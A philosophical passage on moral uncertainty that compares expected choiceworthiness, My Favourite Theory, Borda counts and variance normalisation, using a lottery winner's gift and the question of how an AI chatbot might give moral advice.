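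Jacob Ross proposed extending the method to other theories by finding two options whose difference in value is the same on both theories and using that difference as the common unit. The difficulty is in saying when a difference is the same size on both. Andrew Sepielli suggested that if the ratio of two gaps is the same on both theories, the gaps are the same size. MacAskill and colleagues show that this test leads to contradictions. In one example, Annie and Betty are both 16 and will each live another nine years if saved. A utilitarian counts the years, and a prioritarian in this example takes the square root of each person's total years. On both theories, saving the second girl adds as much value as saving the first, so Sepielli's test implies that saving one girl has the same value on both. That value is 25 − 16 = 9 for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian, so one prioritarian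 point equals nine utilitarian points. If Annie and Betty were 64, the values would be 9 and about 0.54, and one prioritarian point would instead equal about 17 utilitarian points. Sepielli withdrew the proposal.

Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* (2018) makes the more modest proposal of comparing theories only within classes that share principles. On this proposal, if one theory values pleasure and beauty and another values beauty and knowledge, we should assume that the reasons to promote beauty are equally strong on both unless we have grounds to think otherwise. MacAskill and colleagues test this with three theories, each of which shares one value with each of the others. A unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge on the first, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty on the second, and a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure on the third. If each shared value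 is worth the same on both theories that include it, it follows that a unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure.

Tarsney avoids the contradiction by requiring anyone with such beliefs to explain why a value is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues object that this begs the question, because a sceptic denies that people need to have beliefs about such comparisons. The objection is fair as a point about foundations, but in practice someone who has just started to wonder whether beauty matters has no reason to revise their opinion of pleasure, and that is enough to compare their old view with the new one.

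A third theory can sometimes connect two that have no values in common. In another of the book's examples, Abel is unsure whether pleasure matters, or achievement, or both, but he is certain how they would trade off if both mattered. He can use that rate to compare the pleasure-only theory with the achievement-only theory. Beth has the same doubts, but she is certain that pleasure and achievement would be incomparable if both mattered. It would be odd to tell her that they become comparable if only one of them matters.

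The winner's two theories do share content, since both count benefits to relatives and benefits to strangers. But they can be lined up in two ways, as the case of Sophie in MacAskill and colleagues illustrates. Sophie starts out believing that everyone's welfare has value and that her relationships add extra value to the welfare of her family and friends. She then comes to think that everyone counts equally. She might have decided that relationships add nothing, so her family matters less than she thought, or that she should be a sister to everyone, so strangers matter more. The two new views rank all options identically, but everything is more important on the second.

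Suppose again that burning the money scores 0 on both of the winner's theories, and keep the family theory's scores at 40 for the gift to the charity and 60 for the gift to the family. If strangers matter equally on both theories, the impartial scores must be 40 and 0.4, and the charity wins by a total of 40 to 36.16. If relatives matter equally on both, the impartial scores are 150 times as high, at 6,000 and 60, and the charity wins by a total of 2,424 to 60. Reversing the original verdict took 98 per cent confidence in the family theory. If strangers matter equally on both theories, it takes only about 66 per cent, not far above the 60 per cent that the winner started with.

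### A scale outside the theories

MacAskill and colleagues think that Sophie's two possible new views are different theories, even though they recommend the same acts. It would be fitting for her to feel disappointed if relationships add nothing, and to feel a new connection with strangers if she should treat everyone as family. The views also explain wrongness differently. On the first, killing a stranger is wrong only because it reduces welfare, while on the second it is worse because it also betrays a relationship.

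To explain what the difference is, they turn to a debate about physical quantities. Imagine a world exactly like ours except that everything in it has twice the mass. Some philosophers hold that facts about mass are fundamentally facts about which objects are heavier than which. These philosophers can't distinguish the two worlds, since every such relation is the same in both. Others, called absolutists, hold that each object has an amount of mass in its own right, so the worlds differ. MacAskill and colleagues are absolutists about choiceworthiness. They think an option has some amount of it, and that the same amounts exist whichever theory is true, just as a kilogram would be the same amount in either world. Comparing two theories means comparing how much choiceworthiness an option would have if each were true. They add that this explains ordinary remarks such as "this is better than I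 thought it was", which compare an actual value with an imagined one.

Tarsney objected that even if choiceworthiness is a property of this kind, the theories that a person takes seriously need not refer to it. MacAskill and colleagues accept much of this. They offer their account on the assumption that one view about the nature of morality is correct, and they allow that theories which depend on a rival view may not be comparable with the rest. Gustafsson raises a different doubt with an analogy to money. Exchange rates between national currencies don't rely on an international currency, so the dispute should be about whether any particular rate between two theories is better than an arbitrary one, rather than whether a master scale exists.

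The master scale doesn't determine where a theory belongs on it. MacAskill and colleagues think there are infinitely many versions of utilitarianism that differ only in how much everything matters, and likewise for other theories. People should divide their credence among the versions by the usual methods of ethics, consulting intuitions about cases and weighing arguments. We can confidently give little credence to some versions, such as a prioritarianism on which a year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country is worth a million times what it is worth on utilitarianism. Someone who changes their mind should also change their beliefs as little as they can. If Sophie gave up her old view because a theory without special relationships is simpler, she should give most of her credence to the version on which her family matters less.

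An AI that divided its credence like this between possible exchange rates, and averaged over them, would end up close to the answer it would have given by choosing the larger rate. Suppose the winner gives half of the 0.4 to the impartial theory with its original scores, and half to a version with scores 50 times smaller. The totals are 228 for the charity and about 38 for the family. The version with smaller scores contributes almost nothing, and the charity would still have the higher total if the original version had only slightly more than 1 per cent of that 0.4.

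### Working back from judgments about what to do

Ross also suggested getting exchange rates by reasoning in the opposite direction. Suppose a person has 10 per cent credence in a theory that favours one option and 90 per cent in a theory that favours another. If it would be right to choose the first option, the stakes on the less likely theory must be at least nine times as large as those on the other.

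Riedener (2020), in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, gives this idea a mathematical form for theories about which outcomes are better. His theorem has three conditions. Each theory must rank options, including gambles, according to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard consistency requirements for decisions under risk. The overall ranking, which takes into account the person's uncertainty about the theories, must satisfy the same axioms. It must also satisfy a Pareto condition, roughly that if one option is better than another on every theory, it is better overall. When all three conditions hold, the overall ranking can be represented in an essentially unique way as a probability-weighted sum of values on the theories, and this representation fixes how the theories' units compare.

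This suggests asking the winner how likely the impartial view would have to be for the two gifts to seem equally good. If the answer is 50 per cent, the stakes on the two theories are equal, and with a credence of 0.4 in the impartial view, the money should go to the family. If the answer is 10 per cent, the impartial stakes are nine times as large, and the money should go to the charity. Riedener's theorem concerns which options are actually better given the uncertainty, so the winner's answer should be a considered judgment.

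MacAskill and colleagues think the approach reverses the order of explanation. In their example, Kate has 80 per cent credence in common-sense views about spending money and 20 per cent in Peter Singer's view that she must give much of it to the very poor. It seems right for her to donate, but only because we already see that more is at stake if Singer is correct. A defender could answer that the theorem explains what a comparison means and leaves open what makes it true. Even if that answer succeeds, the approach gives little help with the original question, because anyone who can say that the gifts would be equally good at 10 per cent has already decided what to do at 40.

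The method is more useful for the next decision. Suppose the winner answers 10 per cent, then learns that the charity has become so much less effective that its lead over the family on the impartial theory is a tenth of what it was. With the same exchange rate, the charity's side of the calculation falls from 72 points to 7.2, against 12 for the family, so the winner should now give to the family. A chatbot could use a judgment about one case to check for consistency in another, which is useful, though less so than telling people what to do from scratch.

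### Theories without precise numbers

Carr calls everything so far the "easy" problem of comparing theories. She thinks each proposed solution faces objections, some serious, but that there is reason for optimism. In her earlier paper, *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020), she tried to avoid the problem by leaving theories out. On that approach, a person has credences directly about how choiceworthy each option really is, and takes the average. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, says the proposal is unique in claiming to maximise expected value without comparing theories. The winner would no longer need to convert one theory's points into another's, but would need an opinion about how large the difference between the gifts might be. A person who can't say how the two theories compare may not have such an opinion.

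The "hard" problem is how to combine a theory that assigns numerical values to options with one that only ranks them. Carr rejects treating every theory as only a ranking, as many voting methods do, because this discards information about stakes. Carr also rejects numbering ranked options by position, such as 3 for the best of three, 2 for the next and 1 for the last, because this adds information that the theory doesn't contain.

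Carr also doubts that anyone should take a pure ranking seriously. Consider giving $5,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, giving it $4,999, and bombing a school. A theory that only ranks these puts them in the right order but leaves open whether the bombing is much worse than the smaller gift, which Carr finds absurd. More plausibly, a theory without exact numbers still has rough ones, which she represents as ranges. These ranges are like the latitude of Chile, which runs from 17 to 56 degrees south. No single figure would be more accurate, so giving the range doesn't express doubt about an exact one.

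A range of values can be enough for a verdict. Suppose the family theory puts the gift to the family ahead by between 20 and 600 points. At a credence of 0.6, it contributes between 12 and 360 points to the family's side, while the impartial theory contributes 396 to the charity's, so the charity wins across the whole range. If the upper end were above 660, some of the numbers would favour the family, and a rule that required all of them to agree would recommend neither gift. For a theory that really is a pure ranking, the range has no upper end. Carr grants that the usable rules would then permit almost anything, but suspects that if this seems too permissive, the theory was never a pure ranking.

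Ranges represent most people's moral views more accurately than exact scores do, but they still require an exchange rate between theories. Comparing 360 with 396 assumes that the two theories share a unit, and Carr explicitly assumes that the easy problem has a solution.

### What the person would want if a theory were true

Makins thinks the trouble starts with asking how much value a theory assigns to an option. He would have people ask how strongly they would desire the option, supposing that the theory was true. The formula keeps its shape:

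Expected desirability of A = C₁ × D₁(A) + C₂ × D₂(A) + …

C₁ is again the credence in the first theory, and D₁(A) is how desirable the person finds option A on the supposition that the first theory is true. D₁(A) covers everything the person cares about, including their own interests as well as morality.

A winner who loves their relatives might want to help them even if the impartial theory were correct. Supposing that it is, this winner's desire to give has a strength of 70 for the charity and 40 for the family. Supposing that the family theory is correct, the strengths are 30 and 90. Weighted by the winner's credences, the totals are 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 30 = 46 for the charity and 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 90 = 70 for the family, so the winner gives to the family. Another winner with the same credences, but whose desires matched the original table, would give to the charity.

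Makins argues that this solves both difficulties he identified. All the numbers measure the strength of one person's desires, so they are on one scale from the start. The approach also works for theories with no numbers. Someone deciding whether to tell a friend the painful truth about the friend's singing can suppose that the commandment against false witness is correct and then consider how much they would want to lie. People already make similar trade-offs when they weigh the convenience of a flight against its effect on the climate. A theory with enormous stakes determines the result only if the person's desires are equally extreme.

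The philosopher Richard Bradley has argued that comparing desires across suppositions is a confusion, because a supposition is a standpoint from which to evaluate things, and there is no further standpoint from which to compare the results. Makins answers that we make such comparisons all the time, for example when we say that a trip to the beach is appealing if it is sunny but not if it rains. It also makes sense to compare beliefs this way, for example by asking whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive skin test. The beach example is persuasive. The analogy with belief is weaker, because probabilities run from 0 to 1 on any supposition, while desires have no fixed top or bottom.

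Sepielli once suggested measuring moral stakes by how disposed a person would be to blame someone for an act if a given theory were true. MacAskill and colleagues objected that a person might find one theory so depressing that, if it were true, all their dispositions would be weaker, however much was at stake. Desires could weaken in the same way, so the objection applies here too. Makins can accept this because he isn't trying to measure moral stakes. His account concerns what it is rational for people to do given what they want, and it doesn't require them to care about morality to any particular degree. He admits that a person who follows it may still deserve moral criticism.

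That is a sensible account of rational choice, but that is partly a different question from what is right. A winner who asks what is right may not want an answer that depends on how much they would care about doing it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord meant their rule for people who always prefer doing right to doing wrong. Makins replies that few real people are like that. Either description could fit someone who asks a chatbot for advice, so the chatbot would have to find out which one does.

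### The exchange rate in a chatbot's answer

According to the specimen verdict, the main moral views, "taken together", favour the charity. That is true if and only if the stakes on the impartial theory are more than 1.5 times those on the family theory. The winner can't see that the answer assumes an exchange rate between the theories, so can't question it. Even a winner who saw the full table would probably read 990 and 20 as facts about the two theories.

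How serious this is depends on which account of comparisons is correct. If there is a scale outside the theories, the exchange rate is another moral question on which the AI could have a better or worse opinion, and it should disclose that opinion like any other. If Makins is right, the AI can't calculate the verdict without knowing the winner's desires. Two people with the same credences but different desires could need opposite advice, so an AI that gave both the same verdict would be guessing what they wanted.

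Per-theory lists can contain an exchange rate too. Telling the winner that the choice "matters enormously" on one view and that the family is "only slightly ahead" on the other compares sizes across theories. A list could avoid this by keeping each comparison within one theory. If burning the money scores 0, a gift to the family achieves one hundredth as much as a gift to the charity on the impartial view. On the family view, a gift to the charity achieves two-thirds as much as a gift to the family. Both statements stay true however anyone rescales the theories. But a reader who compares the 99 per cent loss from choosing the worse gift on the impartial view with the 33 per cent loss on the family view has unknowingly chosen an exchange rate that makes the best gift worth the same on both.

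A chatbot could instead ask the winner whether it would be worse to give to the family and later become convinced that strangers matter just as much, or to give to the charity and later become convinced that family comes first. With credences of 0.4 and 0.6 in those two views, the charity is the better choice if the first mistake would be more than one and a half times as bad as the second. Many people will find the question hard to answer, and their answers may vary with their mood. But as Makins points out, a comparison can be difficult without being meaningless, and the winner is better placed than the chatbot to make this one.

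## The case for answering from the most credible theory

A chatbot doesn't need an exchange rate if it answers from a single theory. The obvious choice is the theory with the highest credence, and the lottery winner would then hear something like this:

> I would give the money to your family. You probably have special duties to your relatives, and if you do, helping them is the better choice.

This answer follows My Favourite Theory. As Gustafsson states the rule, an option is a morally conscientious choice if and only if it is permitted by a theory in which the person has at least as much credence as in any other. The winner has more credence in the family theory, which favours giving the money to the family, so that is the advice. The impartial theory's scores don't affect the advice, which would be the same if they were a million times as large.

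In 1996 Edward Gracely proposed following the most probable theory, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a refined version in *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014). The rule's main attraction is that it needs no comparison across theories. It also describes how many people already behave. Gustafsson points out that people call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and try to live by the theory they have chosen. But this is weak evidence that the rule is right, since someone who identifies as a libertarian may have stopped thinking about the alternatives.

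My Favourite Theory also seemed to protect people from trading themselves into a worse position. Ursula did this with her three swaps by following My Favourite Option, which picks the act most likely to be right. Under My Favourite Theory, she would follow only Theory 3, the one she finds most credible, with a credence of 0.34. She would swap A for B, which Theory 3 ranks highest, and refuse every later offer. Someone who always follows the same theory can trade in a cycle only if that theory's rankings are cyclic.

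Some faults in the simple rule are easy to repair. MacAskill and colleagues imagine John, who is evenly split between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he may do whatever either view permits, he may sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman's version prevents this by barring John from relying on whichever of the tied theories he has violated most recently. It also uses less probable theories when the most probable one doesn't favour any option over another. Jane's most probable view permits both foie gras and risotto, so she follows her next most probable view and orders the risotto.

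### Small stakes on the favourite theory

The usual complaint is that the rule ignores how much is at stake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has 49 per cent credence that an animal species has moral standing. Under the rule, they should do those animals massive harm for a very slight benefit to a human.

Gustafsson replies that the complaint assumes points on one theory can be compared with points on another. Suppose one option scores 5 on the more probable theory and 1 on the other, while a second option scores 4 on both. More seems to be at stake on the less probable theory, where the options differ by three points rather than one. But the three-point difference is larger only if the two theories' points are comparable. The reply succeeds only if such comparisons are impossible, and the common reactions to the animals' case and to factory-farmed chicken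 are some evidence that they are possible.

Denying exchange rates is a harder way to answer the case of Susan, the doctor who can split one vial of a drug between a human and a chimpanzee. On each of her theories, taken alone, splitting is slightly worse than the best option. Yet neither My Favourite Theory nor My Favourite Option can recommend it, because both always choose something that is best according to some theory. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that Susan's question can't be which theory to accept, because she shouldn't accept either.

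### How many theories there are

My Favourite Theory's recommendation also depends on how a person counts theories. Suppose the winner realises that the family theory comes in two versions, one in which special duties extend to cousins and one in which they stop at closer relatives. The winner finds the versions equally likely, and both favour giving to the family, because the money would go to close relatives. The winner's credence is now 0.4 in the impartial theory and 0.3 in each version of the family theory, so My Favourite Theory recommends giving to the charity, even though nothing the winner has learned bears on this gift. My Favourite Option still recommends giving to the family, because the probability that this is right is still 0.6.

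An AI developer would face the same problem when listing theories. Virtue ethics had the most support, at 37 per cent, in the survey that Takeshita and colleagues used to weight their three theories, so it would determine every answer. If the developer split it into two equally popular kinds, a different theory would determine every answer.

Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two theories as one if and only if the person is certain never to face a situation in which the theories give different prescriptions. This rule settles how to count theories, but it has odd results. A winner who might one day have to choose between a cousin and a stranger has two family theories and should give to the charity, but if the winner were certain never to face that choice, the two would count as one and the money should go to the family.

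Counting theories this finely also leaves almost everyone with very little credence in their favourite one. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Tracy can allocate resources to produce a larger total benefit, distributed unequally, or a slightly smaller total, distributed equally. She has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which favours the larger total. She divides the other 98 per cent equally among 98 versions of prioritarianism, because she doesn't know exactly how much extra weight the worse off should get. These versions disagree only in rare cases, and here they all favour the equal distribution. Under My Favourite Theory, she should still follow utilitarianism, because she has only 1 per cent credence in each version of prioritarianism.

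Gustafsson thinks this objection must rest on one of two ideas. The critics may be assuming that Tracy should do what is most likely to be right, which is My Favourite Option and leads to Ursula's circle. Or they may think the 98 versions should be grouped together, in which case there is a correct way to count theories and My Favourite Theory can rely on it. A more modest principle, that a theory with minuscule credence shouldn't determine the choice, fails too. It is a weaker form of My Favourite Option and still produces the same circles, though less often, just as requiring a two-thirds majority makes voting paradoxes rarer without removing them. Gustafsson adds that a theory may deserve less credence if it contains an arbitrary number, such as the exact weight for the worse off.

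MacAskill and colleagues deny relying on any principle against doing what is almost certainly wrong. Under their own rule, Susan should do something she knows is wrong. They seem entitled to this answer, because people can see that Tracy's case has gone badly even if they have no general rule to explain why. The suggestion that Tracy's versions belong together is more promising, but it needs a principle for deciding when theories belong together, and the one Gustafsson and Torpman offered separates these versions.

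Christian Tarsney suggested grouping the theories that a person can compare with one another and following the group with the highest total credence. This would help Tracy if she could compare the versions of prioritarianism. MacAskill and colleagues point out that if she can't, each version is its own group and utilitarianism again has the highest credence. Makins's doubts about such comparisons suggest that she may not be able to make them.

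### Gustafsson's argument against his own view

In 2022 Gustafsson gave up My Favourite Theory because of a different problem, which arises when a person expects to learn something about ethics. His argument doesn't depend on what the theories are, so we can use the lottery winner's. Suppose another winner finds the impartial and family theories equally likely. This winner knows from reliable sources that a new paper contains a compelling argument for one of them, but doesn't know which one. Reading it will raise the winner's credence in the supported theory from 1/2 to 1/2 + ε, where 0 < ε < 1/4.

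The winner will then choose between two options, called going up and going down. The choice the winner faces depends on which theory the paper supports. The table uses ε = 0.1, so the credence in the supported theory rises to 0.6.

| The paper supports | Going up, on the impartial theory | Going up, on the family theory | Going down, on either theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The impartial theory (credence 0.6) | 5 | 1 | 4 |
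| The family theory (credence 0.6) | 1 | 5 | 4 |

My Favourite Theory recommends going up in both cases, because going up scores 5 and going down scores 4 on whichever theory is newly favoured. The winner can see this before reading the paper, and can work out how good a plan going up is.

Suppose first that the impartial theory is true. The paper is then more likely to support it than not. The probability that the theory is true and the paper supports it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and dividing by the 0.5 probability that the theory is true gives 0.6. So on the impartial theory, the plan of always going up has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. For any ε, the value is

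(1/2 + ε) × 5 + (1/2 − ε) × 1 = 3 + 4ε

Always going down is worth 4, which is more than 3 + 4ε because ε is less than 1/4. The numbers are symmetrical, so the family theory gives the same result. The winner who follows My Favourite Theory therefore knows in advance that always going down does better in expectation whichever theory is true. Moral uncertainty can't justify choosing the worse plan, because the winner is uncertain only about which theory is true.

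The argument doesn't require an exchange rate between theories. Both 3.4 and 4 are amounts of value on the family theory, calculated as if that theory were true. If someone multiplied all the theory's scores by a thousand, the totals would be 3,400 and 4,000, and always going down would still be better. This makes the argument much harder for a defender to dismiss than the complaint about stakes.

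One response is to choose a plan before reading the paper and stick to it, which is called resolute choice. But at that point, always going up isn't the best plan under either theory, so someone following the most credible theory wouldn't choose it. Gustafsson objects that a resolute follower would have to ignore the new moral argument when acting, and that a judgment made before reading the paper has no more authority than one made after.

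The winner's choice depends on the paper's conclusion, which may also seem contrived. Gustafsson gives a longer version without this feature, in which two kinds of choice are equally likely whatever the paper supports. Going down is always worth 6 on both theories. In one kind of choice, going up is worth 7 on the impartial theory and 1 on the family theory, and in the other these values are swapped. A follower of My Favourite Theory goes up whenever doing so is worth 7 on the favourite, gaining one point on that theory and losing five on the other. This plan is worth 5 + 3ε on each theory, while always going down is worth 6, so following the rule is worse on both theories whenever ε is below 1/3.

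### Which other rules fail

My Favourite Option also recommends going up each time, because going up is more likely to be right. So do the Borda rule, which scores options by their position in each theory's ranking, and variance normalisation, which rescales the theories to have the same spread. With only two options, both rules treat the gap between the options as equally large on every theory, so they recommend the option that the more probable theory prefers.

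Gustafsson thinks the problem is general. Without comparisons across theories, all we can say about the winner after reading the paper is that there are two options, the theories disagree about them, and one theory is slightly more probable. It is hard to see what the winner could do except follow the more probable theory. A rule could avoid this by considering earlier options, but a choice shouldn't depend on options that are no longer open.

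Expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem as long as the exchange rate stays the same. At one to one, the winner compares 3.4 with 4 and goes down in both cases. Even a strange rate avoids the problem. If a point on the family theory were worth a tenth of a point on the impartial theory, the winner would go up when the paper supported the impartial theory and down otherwise. That plan is worth 4.6 on the impartial theory and 2.8 on the family theory, so it is better than always going down according to one theory and worse according to the other. Gustafsson thinks exchange rates are probably arbitrary, but he concludes that expected choiceworthiness might still be the best approach. The other possibility he leaves open is that it is irrational to have credence in more than one moral theory, which he admits is of little help to someone who does.

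The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ends its discussion of My Favourite Theory with this change of mind. According to the entry, the failure of My Favourite Option is worse, because Ursula's swaps leave her certainly worse off, not just worse off in expectation. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) may offer a way out. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant imagine a representative for each theory and ask what the representatives would agree to. When a person faces several choices, they think it seems right to give priority in each choice to the theories according to which that choice matters more than the person's other choices. This means comparing the stakes of different choices within each theory, rather than comparing stakes across theories.

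In Gustafsson's example, each representative could give up a one-point gain in one case to avoid a three-point loss in the other, and both would agree to always go down. But they would have to make the deal before the winner read the paper, and the winner would have to keep it afterwards. This is resolute choice again, so the deal works only if an earlier agreement can bind a person whose moral views have since changed.

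### Credences that move between model versions

An AI's moral credences could change when a company releases a new version, or from one conversation to the next. When two theories have similar credences, a small change can reverse the advice My Favourite Theory gives. If an update lowered the AI's credence in the theory that favours the winner's family from 0.6 to 0.49, the advice would switch from the family to the charity for a winner who asked again. With the scores in the original table, expected choiceworthiness would recommend the charity both times.

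Gustafsson's argument applies most directly if the changes are responses to good moral arguments. The person in his example is more likely to end up favouring the true theory than the false one, which is why always going up is worth 3.4 rather than 3. Some changes in a model might be like this, for instance if a new version had learned from better philosophy. Others might come from the wording of a question or from training unrelated to ethics, and these are equally likely to favour either theory, regardless of which is true.

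Random changes in confidence make the problem worse. Always going up is then worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 on each theory, while always going down is still worth 4. The upper limit on ε also disappears. If good arguments moved a person from even odds to 90 per cent confidence in one theory, always going up would be worth 4.6 on each theory, and My Favourite Theory would do well. A model that swung at random between 90 per cent confidence in one theory and 90 per cent in the other would get only 3.

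Expected choiceworthiness also loses its protection when credences change at random. In another of Gustafsson's examples, going up scores 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, while going down scores 2 and 6. At 75 per cent credence in the favoured theory, going up has the higher expected choiceworthiness, by 4 to 3. If the change in credence was a response to evidence, always going up is worth 4 on each theory and always going down is worth 3. If the change was random, always going up is worth 3 and always going down is worth 4, so following the formula leads to the plan that is worse on both theories. A developer therefore can't make a model with unsteady credences safe just by giving it a better rule.

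The argument applies less clearly to separate conversations. A lottery winner asks once and makes one gift, so no single winner follows a plan that does worse on every theory. The company does follow such a plan, because it decides how its models will answer thousands of people before it knows what credences a model will have when it gets each question. Gustafsson's longer version fits this situation well, since different kinds of question arrive whatever the model's credences are. But adding up results across users makes more sense on the impartial theory than on the family theory. On a theory of special duties, one winner's good gift might not make up for another winner's neglect of a relative.

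A company can also use resolute choice more easily than a person can. It could fix one set of credences for every version of its model, and a release is a natural time to do so. This ignores no moral evidence if the changes it suppresses are random. But if some of them reflect good arguments, Gustafsson's objection applies again, so the company would have to find out why its models' credences had changed.

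Credences can also vary within a single decision. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil imagine a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. There is a fire in a room containing scarce insulin and another in a room with an unconscious patient, and the robot can deal with only one. Szabo and Modgil adjust the credence in each theory separately for each action, according to how well the theory suits the circumstances. In one version, the robot considers act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and two-level utilitarianism, under which the robot would normally follow rules and calculate consequences only in unfamiliar situations.

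| | Credence when judging the insulin room | Score of the insulin room | Credence when judging the patient's room | Score of the patient's room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories rank the insulin room higher, but the robot goes to the patient. Szabo and Modgil argue that this result isn't necessarily a fault and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their example, women had higher admission rates than men in each department at the University of California, Berkeley, but a lower rate overall.

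The comparison explains how the patient's room gets the higher total, but it doesn't justify choosing that room. It wins only because the robot, when judging that room, gives more weight to the theory that gives higher scores. Szabo and Modgil adjust the credences mainly because a small robot can't reliably predict how long the blockade will last. That doubt is about the facts, so it should change the scores for saving the insulin, not the robot's credence in utilitarianism. If the robot used the same credences for both rooms, maximizing expected choiceworthiness could never lead it to choose the room that both theories rank lower.

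## Votes, parliaments and bargains among theories

My Favourite Theory needs no exchange rate because one theory decides everything. Equal-say rules also need no exchange rate, because they give every theory influence in proportion to its credence, however large the numbers it assigns. Most of these rules come from the study of voting. Theories take the place of voters, and a theory with twice the credence gets twice the votes.

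MacAskill and colleagues point out that nobody can be unfair to a theory, although the name suggests fairness. If more is at stake on one theory than on another, a good rule should reflect that. They argue for equal say only when nobody can compare the theories, as with total and average utilitarianism, because any exchange rate would then favour one side for no reason.

Most of these rules give the same advice when there are only two gifts to choose from, so suppose the lottery winner can also divide the money equally. Half the money does about half the good at the charity, so the split scores 505 on the impartial theory, midway between the two gifts' scores of 1000 and 10. The split scores 58 on the family theory, because half the prize would already give the relatives most of the security they need.

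| Option | Impartial welfare (credence 0.4) | Special duties to family (credence 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | 1000 | 40 |
| Split | 505 | 58 |
| Family | 10 | 60 |

Expected choiceworthiness still favours the charity, with 424 points against 237 for the split and 40 for the family.

### Counting ranks

The Borda count uses only each theory's ranking. An option gets one point for every option ranked below it, and the points are weighted by credence:

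- Charity: 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8
- Split: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0
- Family: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda count only when every theory provides nothing more than a ranking of the options. They illustrate its appeal with Julia, a judge who is very confident that a defendant is innocent. If she acquits him today, a crowd will riot and kill several people. Her most credible theory, at 35 per cent, ranks a guilty verdict first, a retrial second and an acquittal last. The other two, at 34 and 31 per cent, both rank the guilty verdict last, and one of them ranks the retrial first. My Favourite Theory therefore recommends convicting him, while the Borda count recommends the retrial, which every theory ranks first or second.

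Many voting theorists prefer methods that compare options in pairs and choose any option that beats each of the others. Julia's retrial would also win under these methods. But with all of them, becoming more confident in a theory can shift the choice to an option that the theory ranks lower. In another of the book's cases, Jane, a military commander, has four ways to get aid through enemy territory, and one pairwise method selects arming her soldiers heavily. She then hears new arguments for a theory that ranks this option second, and her credence in the theory rises from 1/16 to 1/4. The method now selects bombing an ammunition factory, which the same theory ranks third. This kind of shift never happens with the Borda count.

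The Borda count's main fault is that it ignores the size of the gaps between options. On the family theory, the relatives lose almost nothing if the money is split, yet the Borda count places the split midway between the best and worst options. The result can also depend on how someone lists the options. MacAskill and colleagues describe a runaway train that Sophie can divert by flicking a switch. With her credences, flicking it wins the Borda count, but if the switch can go left or right with the same effect, doing nothing wins. Their remedy is to give each option a size and, when an option is divided into versions, to divide its size among them. A chatbot would have to choose the sizes itself, since people asking for advice don't supply them.

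### Rescaling the scores

Ted Lockhart proposed a rule that preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between options within each theory. It treats the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad, for example by scoring them 1 and 0. On the impartial theory, the charity then gets 1, the split 0.5 and the family 0. On the family theory, the charity gets 0, the split 0.9 and the family 1. Weighting these scores by credence gives totals of 0.40 for the charity, 0.74 for the split and 0.60 for the family. The split wins because it gives up half of what is at stake on the impartial theory and only a tenth on the family theory.

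Sepielli objected that Lockhart's decision to equalise the gap between the best and worst options was arbitrary, because one could just as well equalise the gap between the best option and the average. MacAskill and colleagues agree, and add that the rule gives too much influence to theories that sort nearly everything into two groups. They imagine someone with 1 per cent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 per cent in a utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value. The lower limit is the badness of forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. If the two theories have the same range across all possible choices, a lie is as bad under the first as forcing those 10 billion people to live in agony is under the second. This person couldn't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her credence in the ban were far below 1 per cent.

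MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how far a theory's scores spread around their average. They subtract the average from each score and divide the result by the standard deviation. Takeshita and colleagues used a similar adjustment in their system. The winner's impartial scores average 505, with a standard deviation of about 404, and the family scores average about 52.7, with a standard deviation of about 9.

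| | Impartial, rescaled | Family, rescaled | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | 1.22 | −1.41 | −0.36 |
| Split | 0 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Family | −1.22 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

One argument for giving all theories' scores equal variance starts from a theory that scores every option the same and so has no influence on the choice. If we plot a theory's scores as a point in space, with one axis for each option, its distance from the nearest theory with no influence is proportional to its standard deviation. Theories with equal variance are therefore equally far from having no influence. A second argument reaches the same rule by requiring that a tiny increase in credence in any theory bring the same expected gain by that theory's own standards.

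These arguments support variance as the best way to give theories equal say, but they don't show that theories should have equal say in every decision. Suppose the family theory's scores were 59.8, 59.98 and 60, so that almost nothing was at stake. The totals under both rules would be the same as before. Equalising the variance over all conceivable choices would avoid this, but MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour using only the options at hand.

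Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, tries to keep some sensitivity to stakes. Every theory gets the same number of points, which are divided among the options in proportion to how the theory scores them. With 100 points each, about 66 of the impartial theory's points go to the charity, 33 to the split and 1 to the family. For the family theory, the figures are about 25, 37 and 38. The weighted totals are 42, 35 and 23, so the charity wins. A theory on which the options are nearly equal has its points spread almost evenly, so it barely affects the result. The method also limits fanaticism, since even a theory with infinite stakes can at most put all its points on one option.

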